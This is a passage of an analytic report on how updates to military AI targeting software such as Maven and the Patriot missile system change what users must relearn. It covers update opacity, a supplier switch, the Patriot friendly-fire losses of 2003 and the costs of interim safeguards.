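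Developers announcing a repair would naturally show users the lorry that the old model mislabelled as a missile launcher and the new one labels correctly. As with replaying the corrected grid, users learn little from this about what the update did elsewhere. They may still like the demonstration. Participants who saw the corrected grid rated it higher for showing how their feedback had changed the player, although it left them worse at spotting a harmful update.

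Solomon and colleagues chose the revealing grids using the true scores, which a developer of targeting software would often lack. The developer could choose cases where the versions disagree, but would still need someone to establish which answer was right. The participants were amateurs playing a game. Trained analysts may do better, though they will have less time.

*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) notes that users who have seen an AI perform well on one task may expect it to perform as well on a later, substantially different task. A staff that trusts an update because it summarises reports well may trust its target rankings too. No one appears to have published a repeat of the Marvin experiment with military staff, so the size of the effect in a headquarters is unknown.

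### Update opacity

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts cannot work out why the current version of a model answers an input differently from the previous version. The complaint that AI is a black box, by contrast, concerns a single version. A tool that highlights the part of an image behind today's answer can't show why last month's answer was different.

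The paper distinguishes three ways of updating a model:

| | How often | How developers find problems | How they collect new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Rarely | Complaints and occasional audits | When needed |
| Dynamic | Regularly | Constant monitoring | When needed |
| Continuous | Regularly | Constant monitoring | All the time, as part of normal work |

Conventional updating gives users months to learn a version's weaknesses, but leaves known errors in place. Continuous updating fixes errors sooner, but the night shift could end up using a different model from the day shift. It also depends on a steady supply of correctly labelled cases, which combat rarely provides. Dynamic updating is therefore the most ambitious form that seems workable for targeting, and even that needs better monitoring than most forces have.

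Hatherley's examples are largely medical. In one, a doctor enters the same symptoms before and after an update and gets two different diagnoses. In another, a doctor works at two hospitals whose copies of the software have learned from different patients and give conflicting results. The second case applies readily to military systems. If two headquarters retrain their own models, an officer who transfers between them brings habits that don't suit the other model, and a vehicle near the boundary between their areas may be marked as a target on one headquarters' map and as a lorry on the other's.

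When a software update changes a system's advice, the cause is harder to recognise in targeting than in medicine. A doctor who gets different advice for the same symptoms can tell that the change came from the software. In a headquarters, new images and reports arrive all the time, so an officer who sees a site move up the target list will naturally assume that new intelligence put it there. The software could prevent this confusion by recording the model version beside every recommendation and marking those that changed only because the version did.

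Doctors can also examine the patient, order another test and usually see whether the treatment worked, while targeting staff often have only what is on the screen. Targeting staff also face an enemy who can exploit a weakness an update introduced. For both reasons, update opacity is likely to be more dangerous in targeting than in medicine, though nobody has measured it in targeting.

Human advisers also change their minds, and a new intelligence officer may judge a photograph differently from the last one. But Hatherley argues that a colleague can explain the change when asked, and that one person's change of mind affects far fewer decisions than an update to software used by thousands. The first point is weaker during a fast campaign, when nobody has time to ask, but the second is stronger because one update can change a military system in every command at once.

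### What the public knows about Maven's versions

Palantir's Maven Smart System shows how much an update could affect. Its image-recognition models find possible targets in satellite pictures and drone video and mark them with yellow boxes. When a user selects one, the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it and ranks them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the attack and watch the result in the same program. CSIS reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and that the system now has roughly 80,000 users, an estimate based partly on Palantir's own growth figures. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

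Palantir says that the software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for choosing and approving targets (Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, 2026). The public demonstrations are consistent with this. But a person who chooses from a ranked list depends on the ranking, so an update that changes the order will change some of the choices.

Several organisations have shared the work of maintaining Maven. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, produced the image-recognition models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for licences and managed the functions that handle text. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the AI office to take over the NGA's role in running and overseeing the system. The Pentagon's research and engineering office was to take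 over cybersecurity authorisation and the Army was to take over the contracts, all by the end of September. It is unclear from published accounts of his memo who now trains the image models.

Feinberg wrote that the new arrangement would bring "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear accountability for performance. Both would help, but outsiders cannot check them. For *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), DefenseScoop asked all 11 American combatant commands whether the transition could disrupt their use of the system during operations. Two said they had no concerns or expected no disruption. Most of the others declined to answer or referred the question to the Pentagon, which cited operational security. Palantir also referred questions to the Pentagon.

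There is no public list of Maven's versions, and no public figure for how often the models change or how many cases each update gets wrong that the previous version got right. Some secrecy is justified, since an enemy who read that a model now recognises a certain decoy would know to build a different one. That doesn't justify keeping the information from the system's own users, and it is unknown whether they receive it.

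### When a supplier's model has to go

Maven also relies on large language models, which answer questions in ordinary language, summarise documents and look for patterns in thousands of detections. Until 2026 these functions ran on Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified networks. In a contract dispute, Anthropic refused to allow "any lawful use" of its models or to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using its products.

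The replacement took longer than that. In mid-September, officials still expected to need until October to move the last classified work off Anthropic's products, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the Pentagon has since confirmed that it stopped using the products, and that a federal appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation on 25 September. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff were still using Claude the week before that confirmation, including to support operations against Iran. *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, TVN24's Polish summary of the BBC report, quotes Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University analyst and former Pentagon official, as saying that such tools are hard to remove once a force has integrated them.

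For the people using Maven, replacing one company's model with another's is a very large update. A contract dispute in the middle of a war determined the timing, and nothing had gone wrong with the model's answers. Analysts who had learned which of Claude's summaries to double-check had to learn this again for the new model. No public comparison shows how the two models' mistakes differ. Even successive versions from the same company can differ widely. A newer Mistral model failed on over half of the mathematics problems its predecessor had solved.

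CSIS describes a tool called Maven Logic that lets users build, test and release their own functions on top of a language model without writing code. This helps a staff with an unusual problem, but it creates small programs that depend on how one model behaves. When the model changes, someone has to retest each program, and the officer who built it may have moved to another post.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and said it would not happen again. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to supply models for classified networks. Having several suppliers protects the department from losing the service. Users will still have to relearn how the system behaves when a model changes, and they may have more to relearn if the software sends different tasks to different models. Palantir describes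 its software as able to work with many models, but the software can run properly with a new model even if that model gives different answers.

Such disputes are rare, but AI companies routinely retire old versions of their models, and the Pentagon aims to offer new ones within 30 days of release, which would make replacement regular. A contract could require the supplier to keep a named version running for some months after its successor arrives, so that staff could finish an operation with the version they know. The Pentagon would have to pay for the extra computers and would run an older model that may lack the latest security fixes.

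### Human checking in the 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised American targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to attack. It has not published the revision, but Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. According to the doctrine, a human currently initiates each action. The document describes an expected move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

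Besides warning against relying on AI output without human oversight, the doctrine holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tool they use. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting says automation is no replacement for human thinking. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-assisted decisions but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

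Updates would be riskier if officers monitored actions instead of initiating them. An officer who starts each action has to look at the evidence for it, while one who monitors looks closely only when something seems wrong, a judgment based on experience with earlier versions. After an update, that officer may watch for errors that no longer occur and let new ones through. Bloomberg's account mentions no rule that staff must learn about a new version's weaknesses before monitoring it.

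Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could help, for instance by comparing a proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flagging differences for a person to examine. Such a check is worth adding, but it may also change users' habits, because people who know that a machine checks for schools may stop looking for them. Some Central Command staff had reportedly relied on Maven in that way before Minab.

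### What it costs to help users adapt

The easiest aid to provide is a release note that lists what changed. A useful note would list the faults the new version fixes and name, with pictures, the kinds of object on which it does worse. Hatherley calls such notes update cards and doubts that developers could maintain them for a system that changes every other day, or that general figures would help a user with a particular case. The notes also take time to read. If each of Maven's 80,000 users spent ten minutes on a note, one update would take about 13,300 hours, the weekly work of more than 330 people. Sending each user only the changes that affect their task would greatly reduce that time.

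Users learn better from practice than from reading, but practice takes more time. If a new error appears in one case out of 50, a user will go through 50 cases on average before meeting it, and will learn from it only if somebody reveals the right answer. A trainer with 20 chosen examples could teach the same lesson in an hour, but only for errors that testers have already found, and only if users can leave their desks. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps has used Maven to match the output of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people with about 20. A two-hour session after every update would take 40 hours of work from a cell of 20, which has hardly anyone to cover for those in training.

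Running the old and new versions side by side shows users where their habits need to change. Suppose a headquarters gets 1,000 recommendations a day and the versions disagree on 6 percent. Checking those 60 cases at ten minutes each takes ten hours, most of one analyst's shift. The servers also have to run two models. Checking the disagreements is probably still the best use of scarce time, because those are the cases the update affected. Staff would have to settle each one on the evidence rather than assume the newer version is right, as many people will.

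Explaining how versions differ is less promising for now. A tool might explain why the new model classifies a vehicle as a launcher when the old one classified a similar vehicle as a lorry. Hatherley warns that such a tool would only approximate how the models work, might make users overconfident, and would give tired people one more thing to read. He suggests favouring models simple enough for users to follow. That could work better for the formula that ranks aircraft for a strike, which has a few understandable inputs, than for a model that has to find vehicles in millions of pixels.

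Developers can take on some of the burden themselves. Bansal and colleagues penalised new errors during training, much as the focal distillation described earlier does. Up to a point, this made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but beyond that point accuracy fell. New errors matter most in cases that users no longer check. Testers could find these cases by searching the logs of a system such as Maven for recommendations that users accept within seconds, and then test an update on them first.

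Commanders can also control when updates arrive. If a staff needs five days to get used to each version and a new one arrives every seven, it spends most of the war relearning the software. Monthly updates would cut this to about a sixth of the time, but known errors would go uncorrected for longer. Urgent corrections, such as removing a school from a target list, should not wait for the monthly update. They can be made separately because correcting one record leaves the rest of the software behaving as its users expect.

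## Using a system with a known fault until the update arrives

An update changes only what a system does after installation. It cannot undo a strike that an officer approved on a wrong recommendation the week before. The expected harm up to that point depends on three numbers:

expected harmful errors before the fix = uses per day × harmful-error rate × correction time in days

Suppose a headquarters' software makes 200 targeting recommendations a day, and 2 percent of them would cause harm if someone acted on them unchecked. If the correction takes 15 days, users receive about 60 harmful recommendations before the fix works:

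200 × 0.02 × 15 = 60

Halving the correction time to 7.5 days cuts the total to 30. So does halving the error rate before fielding. The two improvements look equally valuable, but faster correction helps only with errors that somebody finds. Suppose half of the harmful recommendations come from a fault that developers fix in 15 days, and the other half from a fault that nobody discovers during a 90-day campaign:

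| | Fault that gets fixed | Undiscovered fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fielded | 30 | 180 | 210 |
| Correction time halved | 15 | 180 | 195 |
| Error rates halved before fielding | 15 | 90 | 105 |

But halving the error rate usually delays fielding, and units have to manage with older tools in the meantime. Heavier use can also cancel out the benefit of a faster fix. If the staff doubles its use of the software to 400 recommendations a day, it will again receive 60 harmful ones, even if the fix takes only 7.5 days.

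### Interim measures

Users can protect themselves only after someone has noticed the fault. If detection takes 5 of the 15 days, the system will already have issued 20 harmful recommendations. Interim measures can affect only the other 40, which are scattered among the 2,000 it makes over the next ten days.

The easiest measure is to warn users. If warned users catch half of the 40 harmful recommendations, 20 remain. But a warning has to describe the dangerous condition and how to respond to it. At Dhahran, a reboot would have prevented the failure, but the message to Patriot users did not specify when to reboot.

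Commanders can also narrow the conditions of use. Suppose 30 of the 40 harmful recommendations come from night images, which account for a quarter of all recommendations. If the staff stops using the software at night, it avoids three quarters of the errors but loses 500 recommendations, and an enemy who notices the gap will move at night.

Requiring human confirmation keeps the software in use everywhere but takes a lot of labour. At ten minutes a check, 200 recommendations a day take 33 hours, or about three analysts on 12-hour shifts. If the analysts catch 80 percent of 40 harmful recommendations, 8 remain. They need evidence that did not come from the software, or they may repeat its mistake. Missile-defence crews have less than ten minutes to decide, so they cannot use checks this long.

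Lowering autonomy means taking a function away from the software, for example by having operators choose targets or fire by hand, as Patriot units did after the false alarms of 1991. This slows the response, and operators may be overwhelmed if many missiles arrive at once. A jammed drone may have no pilot to hand control to.

Rolling back to the previous version removes a fault that the latest update caused, but it also restores the errors that the update fixed. It does not remove a fault that was there from the start.

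Withdrawing the system stops both its errors and its useful work. Staff then have to work by hand, and they will make mistakes too. Suppose they produce 40 recommendations a day, of which 3 percent are harmful. That error rate is higher than the software's, but because staff make fewer recommendations, only 1.2 a day are harmful, compared with the software's 4. Staff also find fewer real targets, and some of the launchers they miss may fire on the staff's own side.

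### The Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003

When the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, Patriot had a known weakness in telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. Military aircraft use a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a transponder answers a coded radio signal. Its encrypted mode had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board (2005) was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a thorough fix. An Army briefing cited in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) also described electronic identification as having "low reliability".

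Patriot's software was a second source of mistakes. Operational tests had shown that it sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, found that software upgrades had not fully dealt with the problem and that crews had not learned about it in training.

The Army had taught crews to trust the software and let it run mostly on its own, which suits a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days of war, Patriot faced nine threatening missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made two million observations, one wrong launch per million would be enough to bring down two aircraft.

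On the night of 22 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's display had shown an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at the battery. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found several contributing causes:

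- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
- Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the descending Tornado fitted them.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.
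- The battery had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the inquiry, but Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the transponder and found that the crew had followed the existing rules. The British explanation is more useful for preventing another loss because it also identifies what Patriot's operators and planners could change.

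After the Tornado was lost, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target, and the order added a form of human confirmation without new software.

It failed on 2 April. Patriot reported a ballistic missile near Karbala, in central Iraq, and an officer at the battalion's command centre told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer only wanted them to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that they were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired a missile that destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

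According to Central Command's account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for a missile, and each became more confident because the others agreed. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley believes instead that radar interference had created a false target, and that the Patriot missile found the jet while searching for that target.

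The two accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire, but in both, the standby rule required the officer to make an extra decision with no extra information about the target. If Hawley is right, an order to prepare now caused a launch, so the change of procedure had also introduced a new fault, as a change of code can. A short rehearsal with the launchers on standby and the software in automatic mode would have shown what the order did.

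After the second loss, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, took away the units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units needed specific permission for each engagement, and ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that. In Hawley's view, this removed Patriot from combat. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction would have done.

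### What was corrected later

In Britain, the senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended modifying the Tornado so the cockpit would warn of every kind of IFF failure. He also wanted every aircraft to check its IFF with a control authority after take-off. By May 2004 the Ministry of Defence was carrying out the recommendations. In December 2004 the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* listed satellite radios for battalion command centres and better software for identifying and classifying aircraft and missiles.

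A larger software release, PDB-6, began its operational test in the summer of 2006, more than three years after the losses. DOT&E's *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* reports that Patriot worked markedly better with other air-defence systems. But the new software increased some operators' workload, and some tasks required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley, whose team took part in the test, reported that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still far too frequent.

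According to DOT&E's *Patriot/MEADS*, the next version, PDB-6.5, performed better against some threats and worse against others, and Patriot had become too complex for its operators' training. In fiscal 2015, DOT&E warned in *Patriot* that problems found in a test of the version after PDB-6.5 could affect that version's successor if the Army did not correct them, and it later repeated the warning. Not all of these problems concerned friendly fire, but the Army did not remove Patriot's weaknesses with one update.

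### When a faulty defence is better than none

Despite the losses, there was a good case for keeping Patriot in use in 2003. It engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the engagements as successes, based on evidence from other sensors, and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Army claimed all nine as successes and said Patriot had undoubtedly saved many lives.

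Nobody knows how many people the nine missiles would have killed. Patriot's mistakes killed three people, so using it saved lives overall if the missiles would together have killed more than three. That seems likely, since a single Scud killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran in 1991, although some other Scuds in that war killed nobody.

Keeping Patriot in use led to dangerous incidents as well as deaths. When a Patriot radar locked on to them, some allied aircrews had to manoeuvre violently and call for help to make the battery stop, according to The National Interest's *Fact*. An American F-16 also fired on a Patriot battery, though nobody was hurt.

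Commanders also had options between full use and withdrawal. They could have limited the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles to weapons Iraq was known to have, as the British inquiry thought they should. That might have saved the Tornado without weakening the defence against ballistic missiles, but it would not have saved the F/A-18, which operators mistook for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, agreed routes on which batteries would expect friendly aircraft. These might have protected both aircraft, but pilots would have had less choice of route home.

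Continued use is harder to justify for software that proposes targets. A headquarters can often postpone a strike on a building while someone checks the target, whereas a crew can't delay its response to an incoming missile. Patriot also protected many of the same forces that its errors endangered, but civilians near a wrongly chosen target get no benefit from the software. For the same reasons, the interim approvals in the 2026 counter-drone memo are easier to justify than similar approvals for targeting software would be.

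### Whether expecting an update weakens testing

A force that expects to fix errors later has less reason to look for them before fielding. Testing costs the developer time and money now, while users and bystanders suffer the consequences of a missed error later. This could cancel out the benefit of faster updates. Suppose a developer halves the correction time in the earlier example but, relying on later fixes, releases software with twice the error rate:

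200 × 0.04 × 7.5 = 60

The number of harmful recommendations before the fix is the same as before, and any undiscovered faults do twice as much harm.

Hawley's 2007 report provides the most direct evidence for this concern. During the PDB-6 test, his team judged whether soldiers could operate the new software. The team came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release, on the promise that the Army would fix the remaining problems later. Yet the Army had not acted on similar problems from earlier tests and from the war. Evaluators had often dismissed such problems as training issues to be solved after release, and most were never addressed. The Army had also assumed that operators would compensate for Patriot's classification errors, but had never tested whether they could.

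Weak enforcement made such promises easy to break. Army rules required programme managers to submit a plan for correcting faults in equipment and software, and an independent evaluator tracked their progress. But the evaluator could not require a similar plan from the commands responsible for training. Even recommendations from the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, could go unresolved for years. In fiscal 2010, DOT&E found that the Army had satisfactorily addressed only two of its ten earlier recommendations on Patriot.

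The Patriot record is good evidence that promised fixes may not arrive, but weaker evidence that promising them reduces testing. Hawley belonged to the team that was under pressure, and he describes a push to release software after a test, not a decision to test less because an update was coming. PDB-6 was meant to correct the faults of 2003, so holding it back would have kept the older software in service longer. The Army also tolerated the IFF problem for years when updates were slow, so slow updating does not make a force careful. No published study appears to compare how thoroughly programmes with fast and slow updates test before fielding.

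An expiry date would make such a promise harder to ignore. If a unit receives a system with a known fault, its permission to use the affected function could lapse after, say, 60 days unless the fix is working. A senior officer could renew the permission, but only in writing and after seeing how many errors users had reported. If the deadline fell during a battle, the officer would probably renew the permission, but would still have to look at the errors again and take responsibility for accepting more of them.
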